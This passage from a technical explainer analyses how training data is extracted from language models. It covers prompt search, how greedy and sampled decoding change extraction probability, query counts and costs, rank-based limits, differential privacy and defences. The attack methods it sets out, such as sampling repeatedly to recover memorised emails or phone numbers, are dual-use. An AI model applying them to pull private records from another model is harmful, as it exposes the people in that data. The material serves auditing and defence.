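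The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of deduplication. To keep the number of training steps equal, the developers went through the smaller, deduplicated dataset about one and a half times, so the models trained on it saw some of the remaining passages twice.

### Searching for a better prompt than the true one

The alterations above are crude, and a deliberate search might find a better prompt than the original text. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, had a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, keeping the version whose reply overlapped most with the true continuation. A penalty discouraged prompts that gave the answer away. They mainly tested models further trained to follow instructions. They scored overlap from 0 to 1, using the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For Tulu,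 an instruction-following version of Llama, the score rose from 0.27 with the original prefix to 0.36 with the optimised prompt on GitHub code, and from 0.17 to 0.23 on books.

Much of that overlap is not memorisation. In a separate test, the method scored 0.233 on books from the training data and 0.167 on books outside it. The search also needs the true continuation to score its candidates, so it works for an auditor who already has the text but not for someone trying to discover it. Kassem and colleagues trained a classifier to replace this scoring step. It separated prompts that trigger memorised replies from those that don't with an average F1 score of 70%.

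Liu and colleagues tested this kind of search on GPT-2 with 200 passages of Enron email, and scored each kind of prompt by the average log-probability of the true 50-token suffix. The search started from the original 100 tokens and rewrote them in 72 steps. It barely beat a plain 50-token prefix, despite using hundreds of times more queries. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a limited budget should send the plain 100-token prefix more times, rather than use a search or a longer prompt.

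This comparison is a little unfair to the search, which optimised for overlapping words while the test measured the probability of the exact suffix. It also covers only one small model that simply continues text. A model trained to follow instructions may discuss a bare fragment instead of continuing it, and Kassem and colleagues found their gains on models of this kind. For verbatim extraction from a model that continues text, though, it is hard to find a better prompt than the true preceding text.

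### Prompting without the original text

The best prompt is therefore usually one that only some people have. A novelist can prompt the model with ten shortened versions of a page from their own book and recognise at once when it continues the text correctly. Someone looking for unknown medical records can only guess at the preceding text, and varying the guess gives them more replies that they cannot check. More and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would have to do extra work to check the additional output, whereas they checked theirs against the known answer.

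Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how well prompts extract training data when they contain no training text. They tested three open models, the largest being OLMo 3 32B, and searched each model's full training corpus for copies of its output. They prompted the models with everyday sentences, or sentences close in subject to the training data, after removing any that occurred in the corpus. They also prompted with the first 50 tokens of 1,000 real training documents. Between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 replies to these real openings were at least 50 tokens long and copied in full from a training document, compared with at most 3 of every 10,000 replies to the other prompts.

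Sending no prompt worked better than sending a plausible sentence. In three of the four pairings of model and corpus, unprompted replies reproduced at least as much training text as replies to real openings. For OLMo 3, the average score for near-verbatim copying was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 with one. But most of the copied text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus. A private record that occurs in only one document is much less likely to appear in unprompted replies. The 2021 attack on GPT-2 recovered a few such records, but it could rank its samples using the model's probabilities, which a text-only API doesn't return.

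## Greedy and random decoding on one memorised passage

The text that a prompt extracts also depends on the decoding rule. To isolate this effect, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, changed only the rule and kept the model, prompt and passage the same. They used a 100-token passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, the largest Pythia model.

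### One wrong token

They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens and checked whether it continued with the remaining 50. Greedy decoding got the next 36 tokens right because each was the model's most probable choice. The true token at position 87 ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and diverged from the passage. With the correct token there, it would have completed the passage, since every later token ranked first given the true text before it.

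Top-k sampling, with k = 40 and a temperature of 1, returned all 50 tokens exactly with probability 16.2%, or about one query in six. The usual test, a single greedy query, would record this passage as not extractable, yet the model had memorised it very well. One token ranked second, so its probability was at most 50%, and the other 49 must have had a combined probability of at least 32%, an average of about 98% each.

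The true suffix was more probable as a whole than the text that greedy decoding produced. The earlier beam search example showed how this happens. The difference can be large. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* describes a hypothetical case in which sampling would almost never produce the greedy suffix but would be much more likely to produce a slightly different one.

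Greedy decoding can deviate only slightly from the true text, as four more passages from Wikipedia articles show. In an article about a Japanese handball player, it placed the player at the 1984 Summer Olympics instead of the 1988 Games and got almost everything else right. In an article about a Polish village, it placed the village south-west of a nearby town instead of east. Top-k sampling returned the exact suffix with probability 9.1% for the player and 9.7% for the village. For the other two articles, on a Paralympic team and a sea snail, the probabilities were 14.9% and 7.5%, respectively.

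Someone with only the greedy text would have no reason to doubt the Olympic year. The sampled text also needs care, because these articles follow templates and a model could guess 1988 fairly often for a player born in 1961 without having memorised the article.

In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 13B returned the exact suffix with probability 14.3% under the same top-k setting. Greedy decoding returned a slightly altered version, which was marginally more probable at 14.8%. An attacker who sampled many replies and kept the most common one would probably recover the Pythia passage, but could easily end up with the altered version of *Gatsby*.

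Misses by a single token are common. Among the 10-token suffixes that Chen and Shokri tested, those with one missed token were only slightly less common than those with none, and a 50-token suffix has five times as many positions where a miss can happen.

### Extraction probability

The 16.2% is the passage's extraction probability, written $p_z$. It is the chance that one query returns the exact suffix, given the prompt and the decoding rule. If the prefix is the first $a$ tokens of a passage $z$ and the suffix is the next $j$, the product of token probabilities described earlier becomes

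$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}P_\phi(z_t\mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1})$$

where $P_\phi$ is the probability of a token after the decoding rule $\phi$ has reshaped the model's output.

Greedy decoding gives every token a probability of one or zero, so $p_z$ is one for a passage whose tokens all rank first and zero for every other passage. The usual test therefore can't distinguish a passage with one second-ranked token from a passage that wasn't in the training data.

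Hayes and colleagues calculated $p_z$ by running the model once over the true passage, as described earlier, and applying the decoding rule at each position. One run is enough to compare many decoding settings, which act only on the model's output, and different prefix and suffix lengths, which only change which token probabilities to multiply. The run takes about as much computation as one greedy test, but the calculation needs the model's probabilities. An attacker with text-only access therefore can't calculate $p_z$, although it still determines how often their queries succeed.

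### How many queries it takes

If one query succeeds with probability $p_z$, it fails with probability $1-p_z$. If the queries are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p_z)^n$$

An attacker who wants this chance to be at least $p$ needs $(1-p_z)^n\le 1-p$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p_z)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

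$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the Pythia passage, with $p_z$ = 0.162, an attacker needs 4 queries for an even chance of extracting it and 17 for a 95% chance. On average the passage first appears on about the sixth query, but six queries produce it only 65% of the time. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, 17 queries of this length would cost about four cents.

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if $n$ queries return it at least once with probability $p$ or more. The usual greedy test is the case where $n = 1$ and $p = 1$. They deliberately recommend no values for $n$ and $p$, since a provider might tolerate a higher risk for stock phrases than for personal data. One option they suggest is to estimate how many queries an attacker could afford and make sure extraction takes more, for instance by limiting how many queries each customer can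 send. Such a limit works only if the provider can tell which queries come from the same person.

When $p_z$ is small, a 95% chance of success takes about $3/p_z$ queries, so a passage with a probability of one in a million needs about three million. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, which would take about $3\times10^{21}$ queries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. The paper uses 100,000 queries as an example of a realistic budget, which gives a 95% chance of success for passages with a probability of at least about 0.00003.

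Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling. They took 250 Wikipedia passages, had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations of each, and used the share of exact matches to estimate the chance that a passage appears at least once. The estimates agreed with the formula.

That is the expected result when researchers run the model themselves, because every query then samples independently from the same probabilities. The check is mainly evidence that the calculation is sound. It can't test very low probabilities, since a passage with a one-in-10,000 chance would be missing from about nine in ten sets of 1,000 samples. Samples from a commercial service might not be independent, because the service could, for example, store a reply and return it whenever it receives the same prompt.

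### The same passage under different settings

An invented example shows how each setting changes $p_z$. Suppose a suffix has 50 tokens, and 49 of them are easy for the model to predict. At each easy position, the true token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has 0.01. At the one hard position, the true token has a probability of 0.30 and two other tokens have 0.60 and 0.10.

Under plain sampling, the 49 easy tokens have a combined probability of $0.99^{49}$, or about 0.61. Multiplying by 0.30 for the hard token gives a $p_z$ of about 0.18. The table shows the same calculation for other settings.

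| Decoding rule | 49 easy tokens together | Hard token | Extraction probability | Queries for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | Never succeeds |
| Plain sampling | 61.1% | 30.0% | 18.3% | 15 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 61.1% | 33.3% | 20.4% | 14 |
| Top-p with p = 0.95 | 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 9 |
| Top-p with p = 0.85 | 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 8 |
| Top-p with p = 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Never succeeds |
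| Temperature 2 | 0.9% | 33.4% | 0.3% | 977 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 93.3% | 25.6% | 23.9% | 11 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 98 |

Truncation helps as long as it removes only wrong tokens. With top-p at 0.85, the true token at each easy position exceeds the threshold alone, so sampling always picks it. This removes the 39% chance of an error somewhere in the 49 easy tokens and accounts for most of the improvement. At the hard position, the wrong token with probability 0.60 and the true token with 0.30 together reach 0.90, so top-p drops the third token and the true token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.33.

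The same mechanism can also make the passage impossible to extract, however many queries the attacker sends. At any top-p of 0.60 or below, the most likely wrong token at the hard position reaches the threshold on its own, so top-p sampling drops the true token and $p_z$ falls to zero. At a top-p of 0.61, $p_z$ is one in three, the highest value in the table.

Top-k helps less here because it keeps the same number of tokens at every position. With k = 1 it is greedy decoding. With k = 2 it removes one competing token at the hard position but leaves the 1% competitor at all 49 easy ones. With k = 3 or more it changes nothing, because no position in this toy example has more than three candidate tokens.

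Lowering the temperature never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but it can come close. A temperature of 0.2 raises every probability to the fifth power before rescaling. This makes the easy tokens practically certain, but at the hard position the true token falls from half the probability of its strongest rival to one thirty-second of it. A temperature of 0.7 helps the easy tokens more than it hurts the hard one, so $p_z$ rises. At a temperature of 2, the hard token gains slightly, but each easy token drops from 0.99 to about 0.91, which cuts the probability of producing all 49 from about 0.61 to about 0.01.

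Liu and colleagues measured the same trade-off on their fine-tuned GPT-2. The best k for a passage matched the highest rank among its tokens, which is 2 in the example above. That rank varied widely between passages, so a k that suited one passage was too small to generate another. An attacker doesn't know the ranks, so can't pick the best k in advance. The next section uses the ranks to derive a limit on what any setting could achieve.

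### Larger tests

Hayes and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails in the Pile, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and temperature 1 could extract 9.04% with unlimited queries, about seven times as many.

Even with unlimited queries, an attacker could extract only 9.04% of the passages, because each of the others has at least one token outside the top 40. Some of that 9.04% would also take an unrealistic number of queries, because their probabilities are tiny. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of success could extract only 4.4% of the passages with 500,000 queries per passage, which would cost about $1,200 per passage at the Fable 5.2 prices.

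Because a model might produce some passages by luck in so many attempts, the researchers repeated the calculation for 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection, which they treated as text the model had not seen. After 500,000 queries the rate was 0.3%, compared with 4.4% for the training emails. Spam differs from office email, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that luck explains little of the result.

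#### Few queries

Sampling does worse than greedy decoding when the attacker can send only a few queries. Greedy decoding always produces a passage if every token is the model's most likely next token, but sampling may miss it. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 queries per passage to match the greedy rate with an even chance of success, and more than 169 with a 99.9% chance.

Carlini and colleagues made a related argument in their 2022 work on GPT-Neo, calling random sampling "antithetical" to maximising extraction because it favours novel text. This is right for an attacker who sends one query, but it stops being right within a few dozen queries, and text-only attackers can usually send that many.

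#### Model size

Both decoding methods extracted more text from larger models. The greedy rates were 0.76% for Pythia 1B, 1.3% for 2.8B and 3.07% for 12B. Sampling with unlimited queries reached 16.07% for the 12B model. Larger models also needed fewer sampling queries to pass their greedy rates, with 150 for Pythia 1B and 40 for Pythia 12B at a 90% chance of success.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy tests underestimate extraction more for larger models. The gap does grow in percentage points, from 7.7 for the 2.8B model to 13 for the 12B model. But the ratio shrinks, since sampling could extract about seven times as much as greedy decoding from the smaller model and about five times as much from the larger one.

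A greedy test can also rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that also trained on the Pile. Under sampling, with the same required chance of success for both models, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of queries. A developer who used only the greedy test to choose the safer model would pick the one more exposed to an attacker who makes many queries.

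Trends across thousands of passages don't always hold for a single one. Tiwari and Suh also calculated extraction probabilities passage by passage in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024). Between 30.4% and 41.5% of their passages were easier to extract with a shorter prefix or from a smaller model, against the usual trend.

#### Repeated text

Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on phone numbers that occur several times in the Pile. They prompted Pythia 2.8B with the text before each number and treated the number as the suffix. The extraction rate rose with the number of repetitions under both greedy decoding and sampling, and sampling's lead grew. Phone numbers also suit an attacker who samples, because a person can check the candidates by other means and discard the wrong ones.

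#### The sampling rule

They then varied k, top-p and temperature one at a time for Pythia 2.8B on the Enron passages. More restrictive settings worked better for an attacker with few queries, and less restrictive ones worked better as the number of queries grew. With a single query and a required success chance of 10%, k = 2 extracted about 1.5% of passages, more than greedy decoding, k = 40 or k = 80. With more queries, the larger values of k extracted more than k = 2.

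The invented passage shows why the ranking of decoding settings isn't fixed. A larger k includes true tokens that a smaller k would exclude, but it also adds competing tokens at every position. With many queries, the attacker can tolerate the added competition, and the extra passages that the larger k makes extractable determine the result.

The difference is similar on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, moved a 100-token window through *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* in steps of 10 tokens and calculated $p_z$ for each window. With a 50-token prefix, they counted 15 windows as extracted under top-k sampling with k = 40, and 2 under greedy decoding. The counts are small, and neighbouring windows share 90 tokens, so the 15 may come from only a few places in the book. They also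 used a low cut-off, a $p_z$ of 0.001. A window at that level would take about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of success.

### Choosing one setting for many passages

An attacker who can control the decoding doesn't know the ranks, so they need the setting that works best on average. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared settings in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, using GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is small and old by current standards. They used 1,000 passages from a public extraction competition, each of which occurs only once in the Pile. For each 50-token prefix, they generated several candidate suffixes, kept the one with the lowest perplexity, and counted a success if it matched the true 50-token suffix exactly. They call the share of successes precision.

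Precision was highest at a top-p of about 0.6, where it was 31% above the baseline in relative terms. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised precision from 37.0% to 48.9%. Increasing k tended to lower precision.

These rates are far higher than those on the Enron emails, mainly because the competition used passages that are fairly easy to extract. In such passages the true token usually ranks first, and tight sampling settings mainly prevent random draws of wrong, lower-ranked tokens. A top-p of 0.6 keeps only the top token when its probability is at least 60%, and otherwise keeps some lower-ranked tokens too. This recovers many passages, but it would never return the invented passage above, because a wrong token has a probability of exactly 0.60 at the hard position, so top-p discards the true one.

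The gains from different settings were not additive. Yu and colleagues combined the best individual values for top-k, top-p, temperature and a fourth setting, and reached 48.8%, no better than the lower temperature alone. An automated search over the settings reached 49.4%, with a looser top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.58. Truncation and a lower temperature both suppress unlikely tokens, so applying one leaves little for the other to remove.

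Low temperatures don't always help. A temperature of 1 was best for the two passages that Liu and colleagues plotted, and a moderate temperature is best for the invented passage. The best temperature depends on how many hard positions a passage has and how far the true token trails the most likely one at those positions, neither of which an attacker can see in the text.

Yu and colleagues ranked the candidates by perplexity, which a text-only attacker can't do. They also aimed to name one suffix per passage, which favours tight sampling settings. The Enron results suggest that an attacker who can recognise the right answer and keep sampling until it appears should use looser settings.

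### Repeated queries at temperature zero

Services that accept a temperature of zero generally treat it as greedy decoding. This makes $p_z$ either one or zero, so repeating a query does not change the chance of success. For the Pythia passage, a thousand identical queries at temperature zero would return the same wrong continuation every time, while 17 queries with top-k sampling would probably return the right one at least once.

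Very low temperatures are almost as bad as greedy decoding. To have a 95% chance of extracting the invented passage, an attacker needs 98 queries at a temperature of 0.2, about 3,070 at 0.1 and about 3.1 million at 0.05. Lowering the temperature to get the model's best answer can therefore make a well-memorised passage impractical to extract.

Hosted models sometimes vary their replies at temperature zero, because rounding differences in parallel computation can swap the order of two tokens whose scores are nearly equal. These differences would rarely be enough to select a token that trails the top one by 0.30 to 0.60.

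Changing the prompt can help because it changes the token probabilities. If a new prompt made the true token at the hard position slightly more likely than its rival, greedy decoding would go from never returning the passage to always returning it. Switches of this kind may partly explain why More and colleagues extracted over 20% more text by making small changes to the prompt.

Someone who has the text can do this reliably. Adding the true tokens up to position 87 to the Pythia prompt would let greedy decoding finish the remaining 13 tokens. An attacker without the text would have to guess the missing token, which may be what they want to learn. For example, to get the handball player's correct Olympic year this way, the attacker would have to put 1988 in the prompt.

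## The most that any decoding setting allows

The best decoding setting differs from one passage to the next, so a test that uses only one setting will miss some text that another would return. Liu and colleagues avoid this by calculating the highest probability that any choice of k and temperature could give a passage. This maximum depends only on the ranks of the passage's tokens, which can all be found by running the model over the passage once.

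### The limit for one token

Suppose the true next token has rank $r$, and let $q$ be its probability after the operator's settings have reshaped the model's output. If k is below $r$, top-k sampling drops the token and $q$ is zero. If k is $r$ or more, the $r-1$ tokens that rank higher survive too. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so each of them still has a probability of at least $q$. That makes $r$ tokens with at least $q$ each, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one:

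$$r\,q\le 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\le\frac{1}{r}$$

Top-p sampling obeys the same limit, because it also keeps tokens from the top of the ranking downwards.

An attacker can get close to the limit by setting k to $r$ and the temperature very high, which leaves $r$ tokens with nearly equal probabilities. At the hard position of the invented passage in the previous section, the true token has a probability of 0.30 and ranks second to a token with 0.60. With k = 2, the true token's probability is 33% at temperature 1, 41% at temperature 2 and 48% at temperature 10, against a limit of 50%.

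The main text of the paper describes this correctly, but the proof in its appendix mistakenly has the temperature going to zero. A temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the first-ranked token, so a second-ranked token would almost never appear. The limit itself still holds despite this error.

### The limit for a passage

Multiplying the limits for the individual tokens gives a limit on the extraction probability of a suffix of $l$ tokens:

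$$p_z\le\prod_{t=1}^{l}\frac{1}{r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the rank of the true token at position $t$, given the true text before it. A first-ranked token contributes a factor of one, however unsure the model was about it, because greedy decoding would choose it every time. The formula for repeated queries then turns this limit into a limit on the chance of success after $n$ attempts.

If a 50-token suffix has 48 tokens of rank 1, one of rank 3 and one of rank 5, the probability of generating it is at most 1/3 × 1/5, or 1/15. Even the best settings would therefore need at least 15 queries on average.

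Working out how close an attacker could get with one setting for the whole reply requires the tokens' probabilities as well as their ranks. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.98 at each of the 48 easy positions, and four other tokens have 0.005 each. At the next position, the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and the true token is third. At the last position, the five most likely have probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04, and the true token is fifth.

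| Decoding rule | 48 easy tokens together | Rank-3 token | Rank-5 token | Extraction probability | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never succeeds |
| Plain sampling | 37.9% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 0.15% | 659 |
| Top-k with k = 5 | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.9% | 0.20% | 503 |
| Top-k with k = 5, temperature 0.9 | 58.2% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 0.22% | 447 |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 100% | 11.8% | 4.9% | 0.57% | 174 |
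| Best setting at every token | 100% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 15 |

The fourth row is close to the best that a single k and a single temperature can do. Raising the temperature would make the two hard tokens more likely but the easy ones much less likely. With k = 5 and a very high temperature, each token in the suffix has a one-in-five chance, and the suffix appears about once in $9\times10^{34}$ queries. Reaching 1/15 requires different settings at different positions, with k = 1 at the easy ones, k = 3 and a high temperature at one hard position, and k = 5 and a high temperature at the other.

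APIs accept one k and one temperature per reply. A user could get round this by requesting one token at a time, but only if the model will continue from the middle of its own reply, which Claude Fable 5.2 does not allow. The attacker would also need the rank of each true token, which they could look up only if they already knew the token. Liu and colleagues accept that no realistic attacker could do this. They want a figure that a provider can rely on without guessing which settings an attacker will choose.

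### Counting the cost in bits

To express the limit as a cost, Liu and colleagues define (l, b)-inextractability. An API has this property, for a given set of protected texts, if extracting any sequence of at least $l$ tokens from the set takes at least $2^b$ queries on average. The level $b$ follows from the most extractable sequence in the set:

$$b=-\log_2\Big(\max_z p_z^{*}\Big)$$

where $p_z^{*}$ is the highest extraction probability that any settings allow for sequence $z$. If the suffix in the example were the weakest one in the set, $b$ would be $\log_2 15$, or about 3.9. Each extra bit doubles the cost. Ten bits mean about a thousand queries, 20 bits about a million and 32 bits about 4.3 billion, which would cost roughly $10 million per passage at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier.

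The idea comes from cryptography, where a scheme has $b$ bits of security if $n/p$ is at least $2^b$ for every attacker who makes $n$ attempts and succeeds with probability $p$. For repeated queries, this ratio is lowest at a single attempt. In the example, one query gives a ratio of 15, while 44 queries give a 95% chance of success and a ratio of 46. An attacker who wants near-certainty therefore has a ratio above $2^b$. For a 95% chance it is about three times as high, which adds about 1.6 bits. Adapting each query to the earlier replies doesn't lower the ratio, provided that no single query has a success probability above $p_z^{*}$.

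Because the definition depends on the weakest sequence, one passage whose tokens all rank first makes $b$ zero for the entire set. Almost any large collection of books contains such a passage, even if it is only a licence or a list. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues therefore mostly report the share of sequences that an attacker could extract with fewer than a given number of bits. The value of $b$ can't exceed the number of bits needed to guess every token at random, which is 748 for 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

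#### When any passage will do

An attacker who would accept any of $M$ protected sequences has an easier task. The chance that a reply contains at least one of them is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is at most $M\times2^{-b}$. The level against this attacker is therefore at least

$$b_{\text{un}}\ge b-\log_2 M$$

An attacker who will accept any of a million passages reduces the defender's protection by at most about 20 bits. To keep the chance of releasing any of them below one in a million per query, a provider would need a $b$ of about 40.

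The real loss is probably much smaller than the sum, which assumes that every passage is as easy to extract as the easiest one. The sum also counts each passage at its own best prompt and settings, but a single query has only one prompt, which suits a handful of passages at most.

### 900,000 windows of web text

Liu and colleagues compared their limit with the usual tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They used text from Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl, and moved a 50-token window along it one token at a time, which gave about 900,000 windows. The comparison assumes that the model was trained on this text. Meta has not published the training data, but the assumption is likely to be true for widely copied web pages.

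One run of the model per document gives the rank of every token, with all the preceding text as the prefix, and each rank applies to every window that contains the token. The same run gives the exact greedy extraction rate, since greedy decoding returns a window only if all its tokens rank first. Generating the text instead would take one run per token per window, or about half a million runs for a 10,000-token document. To save time, testers often cut the text into separate blocks and check one suffix in each, but this misses any memorised passage that straddles two blocks.

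The extraction rate under greedy decoding stayed the same however many queries the attacker sent. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40 and temperature 1. With that method, the rate started below the greedy rate if the attacker wanted a 99% chance of success. It rose with the number of queries, then levelled off at about 1.5% of windows, even with 100,000 queries per window.

Liu and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the cut-off, which again rules out every window with a true token outside the top 40. The lowest-ranked true token in the sample ranked 126,122nd, so k would have to be at least that large to make every window possible. As in the earlier tests, though, the best k changed with the number of queries.

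The cut-off is probably only part of the explanation. A window needs an extraction probability of at least 0.000046 to have a 99% chance of being extracted within 100,000 queries, and many windows whose tokens are all in the top 40 will fall short of that. In the Enron test, too, some passages passed the cut-off but would have taken too many queries to extract.

The rank limit has no such ceiling and gave the highest estimate throughout. But a high estimate doesn't mean that the model memorised the text, because some windows of text that a model had never seen were also easy to extract. Liu and colleagues compared Llama with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model that did not train on the Pile. Llama could produce 82.4% of about 483,000 sequences more easily, but GPT-2 could produce the other 17.6% at least as easily as Llama.

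### Why differential privacy does not settle the matter

Many developers who want a mathematical guarantee of protection use differential privacy. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a very small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. In practice, the developer limits how far each record can move the model's weights and adds random noise to every update.

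Liu and colleagues object that this guarantee concerns a ratio, whereas extraction depends on a level. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an attacker would produce a passage without the model having trained on it. Leaving out $\delta$, differential privacy limits the chance with training to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p_0}$$

The table shows this limit for four starting points and two values of $\varepsilon$.

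| Chance without training | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion (a random ten-digit number) | 3 in 10 billion | 148 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 (a random four-digit code) | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 40% | 64% | 99% |

For a long random number the guarantee is excellent at either value, but for text that is already fairly predictable it permits extraction most of the time. In their proof, Liu and colleagues compare the extraction limit with the limit on an attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the training data. At $\varepsilon$ = 1, that attacker's advantage over guessing is at most 46%, while the last row of the table allows extraction up to 64% of the time. When $p_0$ is above one third, the extraction limit is higher at every $\varepsilon$. This shows only that a guarantee is missing, not that a real model leaks, because a model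 need not reach its limit.

Training data can also be easy to detect but hard to extract. Suppose training raises the probability of a phone number from one in 10 billion to one in 10 million. A thousandfold increase is easy to detect, so the number's presence in the training data is not private, but extracting it would still take about 10 million queries.

#### Guessable secrets and unguessable ones

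Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, narrow the disagreement. They prove that differential privacy does control extraction, up to a threshold in how easily an attacker could guess the secret beforehand. Suppose the attacker may submit a list of $m$ candidates, and the provider wants the chance that the list contains the secret to stay below $\tau$, where $\tau$ is at most one half. Under pure differential privacy, meaning $\delta$ = 0, it is enough that the secret has at least

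$$\varepsilon\log_2 e+\log_2(m/\tau)$$

bits of min-entropy. A secret has $H$ bits of min-entropy if the best single guess is right once in $2^H$ attempts. For $\varepsilon$ = 5, one guess and a risk of 1%, the threshold is 13.9 bits. A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits and is safe. A random four-digit code has 13.3 and just misses.

If a differentially private model still leaks text, that text must therefore have been fairly easy to guess, and Che and colleagues put the counterexamples of Liu and colleagues in this category. In defining the attack, Che and colleagues allow unlimited prompts but restrict the final list of candidates, whereas Liu and colleagues count the queries.

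The remaining disagreement is about which leaks matter. A model reveals no secret when it prints a passage that anyone could have guessed. But a publisher concerned about copying still objects when a model prints a chapter of a well-known novel, even though the text is easy to predict because so many people have quoted it. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) similarly points out that a model may emit a string for reasons unconnected with the private copy in its training data. Differential privacy was designed to protect secrets, and Liu and colleagues are right that it offers little protection against copying.

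Repetition weakens the guarantee even for real secrets, because the guarantee protects one record at a time. If the data contains $k$ copies of a secret, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ in the simplest form of the limit becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon$ = 5, five copies raise the limit for a random ten-digit number to practically 100%.

#### What private training did in experiments

Measured results look better than this theory suggests. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times, in the data used to fine-tune four small models of one to two billion weights. They prompted the models with the text that came before each item. After ordinary training, greedy decoding from Llama 3.2 1B extracted 16.4% of the items that appeared 5 times, 64.4% of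 those that appeared 10 times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times.

With differentially private training at $\varepsilon$ = 5, greedy decoding extracted no items in 9,600 attempts across the four models, three training runs each and all the repetition levels. Ten random samples per item also extracted nothing. The formal guarantee is extremely weak for items that occurred 5 to 50 times, so the protection in practice was much stronger than the guarantee. Noor and colleagues also tried limiting each record's influence without adding noise, which delayed extraction in some models and increased it at 50 repetitions in another, so most of the protection seems to come from the noise.

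The models also lost much of their accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma 1B fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, which is no better than guessing among the test's three answers. A model that has learned less will repeat less of its training data.

Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result with GPT-2 and the Enron emails. Private training reduced the extractable share, but making $\varepsilon$ smaller did not reduce it by orders of magnitude, and private training helped least with 10-token sequences. Noor and colleagues counted items that appeared within one greedy reply or ten samples, while Liu and colleagues counted every sequence whose worst-case number of queries fell below a threshold, which could be in the billions. Ordinary phrases in office email will fall below that threshold whether or not the model was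 trained on them.

#### Membership tests as a stand-in

A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data, is an easier way to check a model than extraction. Auditors often take a failed attack as a sign that extraction is unlikely. Liu and colleagues found that the connection depends on which signal the attack uses. Plain likelihood tracked how hard a passage was to extract fairly well. Signals that compare the likelihood with a reference model or with zlib tracked it less well, although the reference-model signal was the best at identifying training text. These comparisons remove the part of the probability that comes from the passage being predictable, but that part helps an attacker as much as the rest does.

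Noor and colleagues tested this item by item. In one set of training runs, a recent membership test separated training items from unseen ones with scores above 0.96 for several models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they used the same test to predict which training items greedy decoding would extract, it scored 0.54 overall, while plain likelihood scored 0.69. *Leak It* (2026) reports that a guesser with no access to the model matched or beat every sampling-based membership test in the study, and that verbatim extraction was very uneven between documents and most common in code. An average over a whole dataset can therefore hide the few documents that a model will reproduce verbatim.

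### Training changes and API limits

To measure defences directly, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of sequences from BookSum, a collection of books, that had an extraction cost of 32 bits or less. They combined two changes to Llama 3.1 8B with a limit on the API.

| Model and access | Share extractable at b = 32 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% |
| The same model after instruction tuning (Tulu 3) and ParaPO | 0.4% |
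| The same tuned model with API limits | 0.03% |

Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests. ParaPO is further training that teaches the model to prefer paraphrasing memorised text to copying it verbatim. Together they cut the share by a factor of 50, and the API limits cut it by a further factor of about 13. The starting figure of 20% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes passages that would take up to 4.3 billion queries to extract. Comparing the rows is more useful than reading any single number.

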